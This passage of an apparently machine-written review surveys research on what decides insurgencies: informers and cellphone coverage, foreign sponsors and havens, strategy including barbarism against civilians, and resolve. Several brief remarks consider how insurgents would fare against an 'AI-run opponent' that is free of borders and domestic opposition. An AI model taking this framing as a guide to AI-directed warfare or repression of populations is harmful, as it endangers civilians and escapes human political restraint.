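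*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) uses the locations and start dates of more than 2,400 cellphone towers owned by Zain, Iraq's largest cellphone company. Land disputes and slow officials often delayed construction, so the month a tower opened had little to do with the fighting. Across 63 districts, the paper estimates that adding about two towers cut attacks by 10 percent in the following month. In the strictest test, this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect fades after about two months.

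Shapiro and Weidmann also looked at attacks around 1,859 towers for 120 days before and after each one opened. Some towers brought service to new places, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. If attacks were falling for some unrelated reason, they should have fallen around both. Instead, areas with substantial new coverage had about 0.67 fewer attacks every fifteen days, relative to the change around the other towers. They put the drop at about 40 percent of the usual level. Attacks also fell in a four-kilometer ring around the newly covered areas, which suggests that insurgents hadn't just moved their attacks nearby.

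American forces could also track phones and listen to calls, which might explain the decline without informers. Shapiro and Weidmann expected such interception to help mainly against senior insurgents, who moved around, so its effects should appear across a district rather than mainly near a new tower. They argue that the local drop is evidence of tips from residents. They couldn't test this directly because records of tips and interceptions were secret.

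Evidence from Africa seems to show the opposite. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers across. Shapiro and Weidmann report that new phone coverage in a square was associated with an increase of 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the chance of recorded armed conflict there the next year. Part of this may reflect better reporting, since journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a place with phones. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that reporting explains the whole increase, but they expect the true effect to be substantially smaller.

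Under the model, the difference may also exist because many African governments had few forces that could respond to a tip, so phones could help rebels organize without exposing them to much danger. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, likewise attribute the differences between countries to the competition between these two uses of phones. But the evidence on how phones affected violence in Africa is still limited. Bailard (2015) repeated the analysis by ethnic group and found only mixed support for the two explanations tested.

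### Whether fewer attacks mean victory

An incumbent that kills fewer bystanders and makes informing safer will probably face fewer attacks, provided it can act on what it learns. It is much less clear whether fewer attacks mean it is winning the war. Condra and Shapiro say that they measure only the short run, and that something that increases attacks now might still help end a war later.

Attacks can also fall whichever side is winning. By Kalyvas's reasoning, a district may be quiet because the government controls it, or because the insurgents do and have nobody left to fight. Insurgents may also stop attacking because they expect to get what they want by waiting. After the United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, the Taliban largely stopped attacking them, and took Kabul in August 2021.

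These studies could not have predicted that outcome because they compare districts in the same country at the same time. Such comparisons are good at isolating the effect of a cellphone tower or a stray shell, but they remove the influence of anything that affects all the districts at once. The American withdrawal affected every district in Afghanistan, so comparing districts could not show how much the government's survival had depended on foreign support.

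## The case that outside sponsors and safe havens decide the war

Wars differ in who arms, pays and shelters each side, so comparing whole wars can show effects of outside support that comparing districts cannot. External support means money, weapons, training, troops or sanctuary from a foreign state or other outsider to one side. Sanctuary is territory where insurgents can rest, train and organize out of the incumbent's reach. *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* (2018) describes external support as one of the most significant predictors of rebel victory. The share of rebel groups that receive it rose from about one in five to about four in five over two centuries, and rebels also came to win more often. But growing aid is unlikely to be the main reason, since most of the fall in incumbents' win rates remained when Lyall and Wilson controlled for external support.

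### What sponsors supply and how a border protects insurgents

In *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001), Byman, Chalk and colleagues examined 74 insurgencies from the decade after the Cold War and judged that foreign states played a major role in 44. Most of these states were neighbors, and they usually acted to gain regional influence or weaken a rival rather than out of religious or ethnic sympathy. Emigrant communities, such as the Tamils who left Sri Lanka, mainly sent money.

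In their assessment, insurgents gain most from safe havens, money, diplomatic backing and, in rare cases, a foreign army that fights beside them. Weapons and training matter less than one might expect, because successful groups learn to train themselves and can buy or steal arms. Foreign volunteers rarely add much to a group's numbers.

A haven abroad protects insurgents because a government's power to police and repress largely stops at its border, as Salehyan argues in *Transnational Rebels* (2007). Insurgents across the border depend much less on civilians' silence, since the government may know where their camps are and still leave them alone for fear of war with the host. RAND notes that a raid into Syria or Iran big enough to deny Al Qaeda in Iraq its refuge would have widened the Iraq war. The protection therefore depends on a neighbor that the government can't or won't fight, and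 insurgents would lose it against an AI-run opponent that controlled both sides of the border.

A haven also lets a beaten group recover. In 2001 American forces and their Afghan allies defeated the Taliban, and the survivors retreated to Quetta and the tribal areas of Pakistan. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan.

Some governments have little choice about hosting insurgents. Byman and colleagues point out that Tajikistan did not control its borders, so Islamist rebels from Uzbekistan could use its territory, and that Lebanon's government was for many years too weak to remove the Palestinian groups that attacked Israel from there. RAND calls this involuntary sanctuary, as opposed to voluntary sanctuary, which the host permits.

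### How sheltered and sponsored insurgents fared

RAND's analysts, led by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, sorted their 89 insurgencies by the kind of sanctuary the insurgents had in another country.

| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

In the wars that one side clearly won, insurgents with a willing host won 20 and lost 12, which gives odds of about 1.7. Insurgents with no sanctuary won 3 and lost 13, which gives odds of about 0.23. The odds ratio is about 7, but with so few wars its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.7 to 31. Willing hosts and insurgent victories clearly go together, but the strength of the association is very uncertain. If mixed results count as failures for the insurgents, the odds ratio falls to about 5.5.

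RAND concludes that sanctuary helps insurgents only when the host country gives it voluntarily. That may be right, but the evidence is ten finished wars with involuntary sanctuary, three of which the insurgents won. Of the 14 groups in this category, including those still fighting, eight had little or no other outside help, which may be why they did poorly.

The record on sponsorship is more striking. RAND reports that insurgents with a state sponsor won about two decided wars for every one they lost, and that where the sponsor withdrew, they won only about one for every four they lost. The first of these figures includes the groups that later lost their sponsors. Separating them gives a much larger contrast:

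| Outside support | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, and it lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Only from nonstate groups | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

A record of 19 wins and 3 losses looks almost decisive, but part of it may come from the way the categories work. A sponsor has more time to leave a long war than a short one, and more reason to leave when its side is losing. The fairer comparison may be between groups that lost a sponsor and groups that never had outside support. The first won 2 of 17 finished wars and the second won 1 of 17, so losing a sponsor seems to leave insurgents about as badly off as having had no help at all. (In one passage, RAND gives the record of the unsupported groups as 3 wins in 18, which does not match its own table.)

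RAND also ran a regression on the 73 finished wars, scoring a government victory as 3, a mixed result as 2 and an insurgent victory as 0. Each step up a three-step scale of state support lowered the score by 0.59, and each step up a similar scale of sanctuary lowered it by 0.26. The first estimate was statistically significant, and the second narrowly missed significance. RAND suspects that a haven may matter less for the safety it provides than as a sign that the host also helps in other ways.

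The support scale, though, puts groups that lost their sponsor at the bottom, below groups that never had one, and the table gives little reason for that order. The regression also leaves out foreign intervention on the government's side, which may have mattered when RAND used the regression to forecast the 16 unresolved wars. It predicted 14 government victories, two mixed results and no insurgent victories. One of the 16 was the war in Afghanistan, which the Taliban won in 2021 as the government's main foreign backer was leaving.

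Lyall and Wilson found a similar pattern with different cases and a different method. They scored each insurgency 0, 1 or 2, with one point for military or economic aid and one for sanctuary in a neighboring country. For wars from 1918 to 2005, the coefficient is -0.81 per point, so both kinds of help together multiply the government's odds of winning by $e^{-1.62}$, or about 0.20. A government with a 40 percent chance of defeating insurgents without help would have about a 12 percent chance against the same insurgents with both kinds. Lyall and Wilson report a larger drop of 87 percent, but their coefficient implies a drop of at most 80 percent.

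This effect is larger than the one for mechanization, but its 95 percent interval, about 0.10 to 0.40, overlaps with the interval for mechanization, so the ranking is uncertain. The coefficient on support shrinks to -0.57 for wars after 1945 but is -1.35 for wars before 1918, which suggests that foreign help mattered long before the superpowers began arming rebels against each other.

### The closing of the Yugoslav border

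The Greek civil war is the standard example of insurgents who collapsed after losing a sponsor. The Greek Communist Party went back to war against the government after the Second World War, and its fighters had camps, weapons and training in Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, in Albania. In 1948 the Greek army drove them out of some of their mountain bases, but they slipped across the border, regrouped, and came back to set up new positions. Then Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with the Soviet Union, while the Greek communists stayed loyal to Moscow. Tito closed the border in July 1949, and the war ended later that year.

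The insurgents had other problems by then. In late 1947 they had begun to hold ground and fight as regular light infantry, which made them easier targets for a better-armed opponent. The army had grown from about 90,000 soldiers in 1946 to nearly 200,000, against perhaps 20,000 insurgents, and it had substantial American aid and a new, respected commander. The insurgents were already on the defensive by early summer, before Tito acted. Some historians put more weight on the communists' muddled political program.

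The border closed after the army's gains that spring, so the closing cannot explain them. But it may explain why the insurgents' defeats in 1949 were final, because in 1948 they had recovered from defeats by crossing the border. RAND considers the loss of Yugoslavia essential, but it also lists the stronger army and the insurgents' change of tactics as factors, and it does not say which of the three mattered most.

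Losing a foreign haven would have mattered less in Iraq's Anbar province. Insurgents there needed little from Syria, because many were former soldiers and the old army's munitions lay scattered around the countryside. RAND doubts that closing the Syrian border would have ended their campaign. It links Al Qaeda's defeat in Anbar more closely to the loss of refuges inside Iraq, as tribal militias turned against the group and American troops moved into small outposts.

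Algeria is a harder case for the theory. Morocco, Tunisia and Libya willingly gave the FLN sanctuary, but Jeffrey Record, a defense scholar whom RAND cites, argues that the French defeated its fighters mainly by cutting them off from outside aid. France still gave up Algeria. If Record is right, a government can defeat insurgents on the battlefield by isolating them and still lose the war.

### Aid that prolongs wars

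Research on how long civil wars last makes outside support look less decisive. Studies by Regan and by Balch-Lindsay and Enterline associated foreign intervention with longer wars, particularly when both sides had backers. Each sponsor can offset the other's aid, so neither side wins and neither is desperate enough to settle. Han and Keskin (2025) object in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* that such research treats each side's backers as a single bloc. They argue that a war's length depends on how individual sponsors are linked to their rivals on the other side.

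North Yemen shows how a little aid can prevent a defeat. After a coup in 1962, Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers to defend the new republic against royalist insurgents. Saudi Arabia gave the royalists money and political backing but no troops, and this was enough to bring the war to a standstill within a year of the coup. The war ended in 1970 with the royalists sharing power.

The kind of aid also affects how long a war lasts. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, argue that money and guns are especially likely to keep a war going because rebels can use them in many ways. A government that learns of a foreign payment can't easily tell how much stronger the rebels will become, so the two sides struggle to agree on a fair settlement. According to *External Support and Civil War Termination*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study,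 wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received money as when they received other kinds of support. Wars were shorter when foreign troops fought for the rebels and longer when they fought for the government.

These results fit with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that weak rebels can fight on for years at the edges of a country without forcing concessions. A camp across the border is also beyond the government's reach, so it may keep a group alive that would otherwise have disappeared, though the group may still never win.

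The largest recent dataset on foreign backing comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden and covers 1975 to 2017. *External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show that the number of outside supporters has risen dramatically. But sending troops has become the main form of support, and a growing share of interventions favor governments, so more foreign involvement doesn't necessarily mean more help for insurgents.

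### Whether sponsors pick winners

Sponsors may pick groups that were going to win anyway, so none of these win rates proves that sponsors' help makes a difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that strong groups win 70 percent of decided wars and weak groups 10 percent, with or without a haven. If 85 percent of the groups with a willing host are strong, but only 15 percent of the groups with no haven are, then groups with a willing host will win 61 percent of their decided wars and groups with no haven 19 percent. The actual figures in RAND's data are 62.5 and 19 percent. Hosts' choice of strong groups could therefore produce the entire pattern, but only if hosts were remarkably good at judging which groups are strong.

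Some evidence suggests that sponsors don't choose rebels on strength alone. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that moderately strong groups are the most likely to get help. Their explanation is that support requires both a willing sponsor and rebels who will accept its conditions. Presumably the weakest groups get few offers and the strongest don't need to accept them. Support was also more likely where the rebels had ties to people in other countries, where the government had a foreign rival, and where the government itself had foreign support. A sponsor that acts out of rivalry may back whichever group is available. If sponsored rebels more often face sponsored governments, their opponents are tougher, which would make the aid look less useful than it is.

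The problem remains because the weakest groups, which attract few sponsors, would make up much of the comparison group and lose most of their wars anyway. Neither RAND's regression nor Lyall and Wilson's includes a measure of how strong the insurgents were before they received help.

Comparing win rates with and without foreign help can be misleading. In RAND's data, governments that received foreign troops or air support won 4 wars and lost 5, while governments without significant foreign help won 22 and lost 17. RAND concludes in its summary that governments do slightly better with no external support. But a government usually asks for foreign troops because it is in trouble, so the difference doesn't prove that the help was ineffective. A similar comparison among insurgents doesn't prove that aid works.

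Better evidence would come from sponsors that left for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Tito's quarrel with Moscow comes close, although he may have found it easier to abandon an ally who was already losing. Another case is the Kurdish revolt in Iraq, which collapsed in the mid-1970s when Iran dropped it as part of a border settlement with Baghdad. Both cases suggest that outside support matters, but they are famous partly because the collapses were so dramatic.

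A fairer test would take all 20 insurgencies in RAND's data that lost state support and compare those whose sponsors left for their own reasons with those whose sponsors gave up on a losing side. RAND did not do this; it asked analysts whether the sponsor had switched sides and whether the loss of support had doomed the insurgency, but not why the sponsor had left. Until someone makes that comparison, the most reasonable reading is that outside support helps insurgents win, but by less than the raw records suggest.

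### What insurgents give up

Sponsors, particularly states, usually want some control in return for their help. Byman and colleagues also warn that a large flow of money can lead to corruption, crime and feuding within a movement. Foreign fighters may add to its numbers but damage its claim to represent the nation, especially if they abuse civilians. Some sponsors make rivalries worse by backing one rebel group against another, either to control the movement or to keep out a competing state.

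Lyall and Wilson's argument about armies suggests another drawback of foreign support. Insurgents who get their food, money and weapons from abroad depend less on villagers, so they have less reason to learn about them or treat them well. If civilians respond by informing on them, the insurgents will find it harder to hide.

The Angolan rebel movement UNITA shows that having many sponsors may do little to help an insurgency. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, received help from at least a dozen foreign governments. China trained a handful of fighters in the 1960s and sent a few weapons, but later shifted its support among rival groups. Egypt took over as the main backer but didn't send enough arms or trainers. When UNITA cut a railway, it blocked trade to Zambia, one of the sponsors it relied on.

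After Portugal's colonial government collapsed in 1974, UNITA's main rival, the MPLA, took power with Soviet backing. South Africa invaded on UNITA's side in 1975. The Soviet Union answered with tanks and combat aircraft for the MPLA, Cuba sent thousands of troops, and South Africa had to withdraw. Savimbi kept fighting, with changing sponsors, until government forces killed him in 2002.

RAND blames UNITA's failure largely on this unsteady support, though it concedes that this may be impossible to prove. The MPLA's sponsors also gave more. RAND advises states not to back an insurgency unless they can sustain their support for 10 to 16 years, but a sponsor that only wants to cause trouble for a neighbor doesn't need to stay that long.

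## The case that strategy decides the war

The Greek communists had given up guerrilla tactics before they lost their haven in Yugoslavia. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, argues that such choices of strategy explain the outcomes of unequal wars better than power, resolve or type of government. A weak side will probably lose if it fights the way its opponent does, but has a good chance of winning if it fights differently.

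### Direct and indirect strategies

A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy targets its will to fight. A strong attacker can attack directly or use an indirect strategy that Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians. A weak defender can meet the attacking army in battle, which is a direct defense, or fight as guerrillas, which is an indirect one. The table shows which side should win under each combination of strategies.

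| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side | Weak side |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side | Strong side |

When both sides fight battles, the stronger army keeps its full advantage. Guerrillas avoid the battles it would win. This leaves their farms, towns and often their families under enemy control, but it gains them time. A long war hurts the stronger side because its leaders and public expected a quick victory. As the war continues, the leaders either escalate, which increases losses, or look incompetent, and the pressure to withdraw grows. This part of the argument would not apply to an AI-run opponent with no public or rival elites to satisfy.

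Bombing cities to break a country's will falls in the lower left cell. It is slow and tends to strengthen that will instead, as German bombing did in Britain.

### The record since 1800

Arreguín-Toft tested this on 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War, a widely used academic dataset. In each, the strong side had at least ten times the power of the weak side, measured as population multiplied by the number of soldiers. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures for the strong side. The published case list gives no strategy for 27 wars and no outcome for one other, which leaves 169 with both.

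| Approaches | Strong side won | Strong side did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 112 (76 percent) | 35 (24 percent) |
| Opposite | 8 (36 percent) | 14 (64 percent) |

These counts from the case list match the reported results, in which strong sides won 76 percent of same-approach wars and weak sides won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. The weak side's odds of success were about 5.6 times as high when the approaches differed, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.2 to 14 because there were only 22 such wars. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, as they should if the argument about delay is right.

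Among wars that began in 1950 or later, weak sides succeeded in 7 of the 8 opposite-approach wars and 12 of the 30 same-approach ones, so the pattern is not just a result of weak sides doing better in recent times.

Strategy explains much less of why strong sides came to lose more often. Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to imitation after the Second World War, when the major powers copied the fast armored warfare that had succeeded in Europe, while rebels from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China. Opposite-approach wars rose from 6 percent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950. But the strong side's win rate changed much more over the same period, falling from 88 percent to 49 percent, according to Arreguín-Toft's later book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*.

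Most of the decline in the strong side's win rate must have some cause other than the rise in opposite-approach wars. At the win rates in the table, a 16-point rise in those wars would lower the overall rate by only 6 or 7 points, about a sixth of the fall. Strong sides also began losing more wars in which the approaches matched, winning 28 of the 30 that began before 1850 but only 18 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later.

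### Barbarism

Arreguín-Toft expects barbarism to work against guerrillas because guerrillas depend on civilians for food, information and recruits, and killing, deporting or imprisoning those civilians removes that support. In the Caucasus, Russian columns made no headway for years against Muslim fighters who struck from the forests of Chechnya. The Russians then cut down much of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and, by 1859, had destroyed the fighters' mountain strongholds.

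Guerrillas are vulnerable to such methods because their strategy assumes the enemy will show some restraint. In 1900, the commanders of the Boers, who were fighting British rule in South Africa, were closely divided over whether to surrender or continue as guerrillas. They chose to fight on because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. An opponent willing to destroy whole populations would leave guerrillas with even less to rely on.

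Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism always backfires when the goal is lasting political control. French forces used torture to defeat the insurgents in Algiers in 1957, but the torture turned opinion in France against the war and stiffened Algerian resistance. Barbarism can also damage the army that uses it. The later book quotes a German commander in occupied Poland who complained that massacres were spreading brutality and "moral depravity" among the troops. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) similarly found, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, that governments often won phases of a war through repression but usually lost the war.

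The theory isn't entirely consistent about barbarism. Arreguín-Toft classifies it as an indirect strategy, aimed at the enemy's will to fight, yet he says it defeats guerrillas by destroying their capacity to fight, which is how direct strategies are supposed to work. The theory also fits some of the most famous guerrilla victories badly. He classifies Algeria's war against France and the Afghan war against the Soviet Union as same-approach wars, which the strong side should have won.

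### Objections to the test

The ten-to-one threshold is less demanding than it sounds. The measure multiplies population by soldiers, so a country with 3.2 times as many of each counts as ten times as powerful. The measure also ignores wealth and technology, and it is unclear what population to assign to a rebel group. Arreguín-Toft replies that the measure is imperfect but, unlike national income, can be calculated for wars back to 1800. The threshold would distort the comparison of strategies only if the power gap differed between same-approach and opposite-approach wars. That is possible, and Arreguín-Toft reports no check for it.

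A more serious problem for studying insurgencies is that the 197 cases include many wars between regular armies, such as the Gulf War of 1991. Arreguín-Toft expects the same logic to hold when governments fight rebels. Testing this would require comparing direct attacks with barbarism only in wars where the weak side fought as guerrillas. The published list doesn't allow this comparison because it records only whether the two sides' approaches were the same or opposite.

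Strategies also change during a war. Arreguín-Toft found more than one combination of strategies in 39 wars. Where they came one after another, the last one counts, so the Boer war is a same-approach war because it ended with camps against guerrillas. Where they overlapped, as in Vietnam, Arreguín-Toft judged which mattered most on balance. (The text says that Vietnam counts as opposite-approach, but the case list has it as same-approach. Correcting the list would slightly strengthen the result.)

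Arreguín-Toft argues that reducing each war to one combination of strategies makes the test harder to pass, because it hides the failures that strong sides recovered from by changing strategy. The contrast is sharper when each phase counts separately. Weak sides won 78 percent of the phases in which the two sides used opposite approaches and 23 percent of those in which they used the same approach. But it is harder to say who won a phase than who won a war. For example, Arreguín-Toft credits the United States with winning one part of the guerrilla war in South Vietnam, largely through the Phoenix program, which targeted the leaders of the Viet Cong insurgents.

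The figures are also simple cross-tabulations, without the controls that Lyall and Wilson used. Arreguín-Toft did check whether outside support explained the result, and found that weak sides without it were still three times as likely to succeed when the approaches differed. Many other explanations remain, including that the course of the war determines the strategy. Armies often turn to barbarism after failing to win quickly, and North Vietnam put more into guerrilla war after losing large battles. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the data can show only a correlation and uses a case study of Vietnam to argue for causation.

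If strategy matters this much, it is also puzzling that strong armies keep choosing the wrong one. Hartigan (2009), in *Why the Weak Win Wars*, used game theory to argue that a seemingly poor strategy can be rational at the start of a war but not once the war drags on. Hartigan attributes sticking with it that long mainly to a military's habits, and finds that the American military leans too far toward direct attack. This makes the strategic explanation hard to separate from Lyall and Wilson's, because an army full of tanks is built for direct attack. If guerrillas defeat it, the cause could be its strategy, its poor local information or both.

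### Whether guerrilla war helps the weak

Balcells and Kalyvas found that rebels won only 11 percent of irregular wars, which seems to contradict Arreguín-Toft. They classify civil wars by "technology of rebellion", meaning the military means of both sides taken together. Governments won only 38 percent of conventional wars, a much smaller share than they won of irregular wars. Half of symmetric nonconventional wars, in which both sides are poorly armed, ended in draws.

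Balcells and Kalyvas also compared wars that were similar in length, foreign support, income and other respects. Rebels' odds of winning were about four times as high in conventional wars as in irregular wars, while governments' odds were about a third as high. In a second dataset, the result for governments held, but the rebels' advantage in conventional wars was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The finding that governments do better in irregular wars is therefore better supported.

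Guerrillas would not necessarily do better by fighting conventionally, because rebels in conventional wars tend to have much larger forces as well as heavy weapons. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells 2010) argues that rebels fight as guerrillas when a government could crush them in open battle. Arreguín-Toft's comparison is more relevant to what such a group should do, because every weak side in it is heavily outmatched. Together, the two results suggest that guerrilla methods improve a weak group's chances, but the chances are still poor.

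Rebels also do not choose their methods freely. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute much of the strength of Cold War guerrilla movements to superpower support, especially Soviet support for Marxist rebels. When that support ended, irregular wars became much less common. Arreguín-Toft himself says that guerrilla war requires a sanctuary and a supportive population, so the strategy depends on factors that other scholars treat as separate explanations. His theory also considers only armed strategies, although some movements have fought governments without weapons.

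### What winning governments had in common

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues 2013) studies strategy from the government's side, covering 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. Paul explains in a summary, also titled *Paths to victory*, that the team left 12 of them out of the statistical analysis because the end of colonialism or apartheid, rather than the quality of the counterinsurgency, had decided them. The team compared wins with losses among the other 59 to test 24 ideas about counterinsurgency, from resettling villagers to putting more troops on the ground, and found strong support for 17.

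Paul described the main results in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Every government that won had a force that could adapt, and both the government and its own troops showed real commitment. Each winner also reduced the insurgents' tangible support, meaning their ability to replace money, fighters and equipment. No government that lost met all three conditions. The quality of a government's forces mattered more than their size. Governments with foreign troops won 14 of 28 wars, about the same rate as governments without them.

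Tangible support is different from popularity. Insurgents with little local sympathy may still get money and weapons from a foreign sponsor, and popular insurgents may run out of ammunition. An earlier RAND study tested 20 approaches on 30 insurgencies from 1978 to 2008. Governments won eight of them, according to RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010). Paul and Clarke's *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008* reports that popular support mattered but that cutting tangible support was the best single predictor of government success. This fits the evidence on sponsors and havens, since closing a border is one way to cut supplies. But insurgents who are already losing find it harder to raise money and recruits, so defeat may cause some of the loss of support.

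In the earlier study, the balance of good and bad practices correctly sorted all 30 wars into wins and losses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers selected the practices using the same 30 wars, already knowing who had won each one. They also found that good practices "run in packs". If capable governments do most things well, we can't tell from the data which of those things won the war, or whether some underlying strength of the government explains them all.

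*Paths to Victory* also found that no government won unless it could overmatch the insurgents and force them to fight as guerrillas, and that several governments gained that ability only partway through the war. Being driven back to ambushes was a setback for insurgents who could have held territory and fought openly. This supports Balcells and Kalyvas's view that irregular war usually favors the government, even if it is the best choice left to a weak group.

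### Terrorism by insurgents

Insurgents also have to decide how much violence to use against civilians. RAND studied 89 insurgencies and found that insurgents who used indiscriminate terrorism tended to lose. This may be because such violence gives civilians more reason to inform on them, an explanation consistent with Berman and colleagues' model and much of the evidence from Iraq.

The insurgents' weakness could also produce this pattern. A group that can no longer attack soldiers may turn to bombing markets, in which case terrorism would be a sign that it was losing rather than the reason it lost. Arreguín-Toft compares terrorism to the bombing of cities, because both hurt civilians to get them to press their government to give in. By that logic, terrorism should work best where citizens can influence their government.

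## The case that the side with more resolve wins

An older explanation is that insurgents win when they care more about the war than their opponent does. It also depends on citizens' influence over their government. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) applied this explanation to great powers fighting insurgents abroad. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there and lost anyway, and an American force of 500,000 later had to leave Vietnam. Mack concluded that such powers lose because politics at home stops them from using all their strength.

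### Limited and total war

The insurgents in these wars could not invade France or the United States. The great power could replace the soldiers they killed, so they could win only if its government became unable or unwilling to send more. The insurgents, meanwhile, had a foreign army in their own country. In Mack's terms, the war was total for them and limited for the great power. Even at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there were only about a quarter of 1 percent of the American population.

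A country fighting for survival puts the war before everything else, but in a limited war the army competes with every other public purpose for money and attention. If the insurgents avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses, the great power sends more troops, which may mean higher taxes, inflation and a draft. Civilians and soldiers then ask what their sacrifices are for. As evidence of soldiers' doubts, Mack points to the mutinies, desertions and killings of officers in the last years of the American war in Vietnam. Moral objections also grow when survival isn't at stake. The firebombing of Dresden caused no outrage in Britain during the Second World War, while the use of napalm in Vietnam caused widespread protest.

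The political argument then takes up time that politicians wanted for other things. If generals spread their soldiers out to hold territory, small units become vulnerable, but if they concentrate them, they leave other areas unguarded. More troops would solve this but would increase opposition at home, and bringing troops home to calm that opposition makes the military problem worse.

This is why a battle may matter far more politically than militarily. Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but the defeat ended the French government's ability to continue the war. The Vietnamese communists suffered terrible losses in the Tet offensive of 1968, but President Johnson still decided not to run again, and Washington refused the army's request for more troops for the first time.

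The great powers won most of their colonial wars in the nineteenth century, even though they had equally little at stake in them. Mack argues that those wars ended before losses could build up, because local forces often met European armies in open battle. The Boers and the Irish held out longer, and both wars caused serious opposition in Britain. So unequal stakes help only insurgents who can survive, and Mack deliberately leaves it to others to explain how they survive. His examples are also mostly wars that insurgents won. British forces defeated insurgents in Malaya and Kenya, although Britain's survival wasn't at stake there either.

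What each side stands to lose is a better test of its resolve than who won, because we can judge it before the war. European settlers in a colony, for example, have far more to lose than the government in Europe, and Mack expects them to fight harder. When France decided to leave Algeria, settler diehards turned to terrorism, and the French army's last task there was to hunt them down. The white settlers of Rhodesia broke away from Britain. Mack thought such settlers could be more formidable enemies than the much stronger country they came from, because they would feel almost no restraint in using force.

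### Voters and casualties

Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) puts more weight on the type of government. As Lyall and Wilson summarize it, educated middle-class voters won't accept the casualties or the moral compromises that counterinsurgency requires. In a passage quoted by RAND, Merom says that democracies find it "extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" enough to win. Insurgents also try to provoke democracies into brutality, because it turns the democracies' own citizens against the war. Merom's cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

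Mack agrees that open political systems are more vulnerable, but he expects a long limited war to divide a dictatorship too, with the ruling elite arguing among themselves. His example was Portugal, which was then fighting insurgents in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. The Portuguese could not protest openly, but thousands emigrated, and younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community, which would require ending the wars. Shortly after Mack finished the main text, officers overthrew the government, and Portugal soon gave up its African colonies.

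Casualties may reduce support because people weigh the deaths against what the war is for, or because they take the deaths as a sign that the war is going badly. The classic evidence is John Mueller's *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), which compared polls on the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Mueller found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold. So a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 casualties lowers support by 15 points, but a further rise to 20,000 lowers it by only another 4.5. Total casualties can only rise, however, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effect of time passing without victory.

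*Success Matters* (Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, 2005/06) found that Americans' tolerance for deaths in Iraq depended most on whether they expected the war to succeed, and also on whether they thought it was right. This suggests that guerrillas don't need to kill large numbers of soldiers if they can make the war look endless. That explanation fits the reaction to Tet better than the number of deaths alone does.

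Uncrewed weapons should weaken this pressure, because no crew dies when a drone is shot down. In Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through simulated crises. Some groups were told that an opponent had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down an aircraft with a crew. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. The study measured officials' reactions to a single incident, not voters' support for a long war, but it suggests that people respond less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew.

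Using machines to fight would not remove the other reasons for domestic opposition that Mack lists, such as taxes and moral objections. Mack notes that American bombing drove more civilians from their homes in Laos than in Vietnam, yet caused much less controversy. He attributes this to the exclusion of reporters, but the bombing also put far fewer American soldiers at risk. A government that fights mainly with machines might therefore face only mild opposition at home, and an AI-run opponent with no soldiers or voters would face no such opposition.

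### Whether democracies lose more often

Lyall and Wilson scored how democratic each government was in the year before the war, on a 21-point scale. Since 1945, each additional point has been associated with about 5 percent lower odds of winning, so a government ten points more democratic would have about 40 percent lower odds. They found no reliable effect for 1800 to 1917, or for 1918 to 2005 as a whole. Stable democracies also did not do significantly worse than other governments after 1945. The effect could therefore come partly from differences among undemocratic governments, which Merom's theory doesn't address. They also say it is unclear why voters would have started to matter only in 1945.

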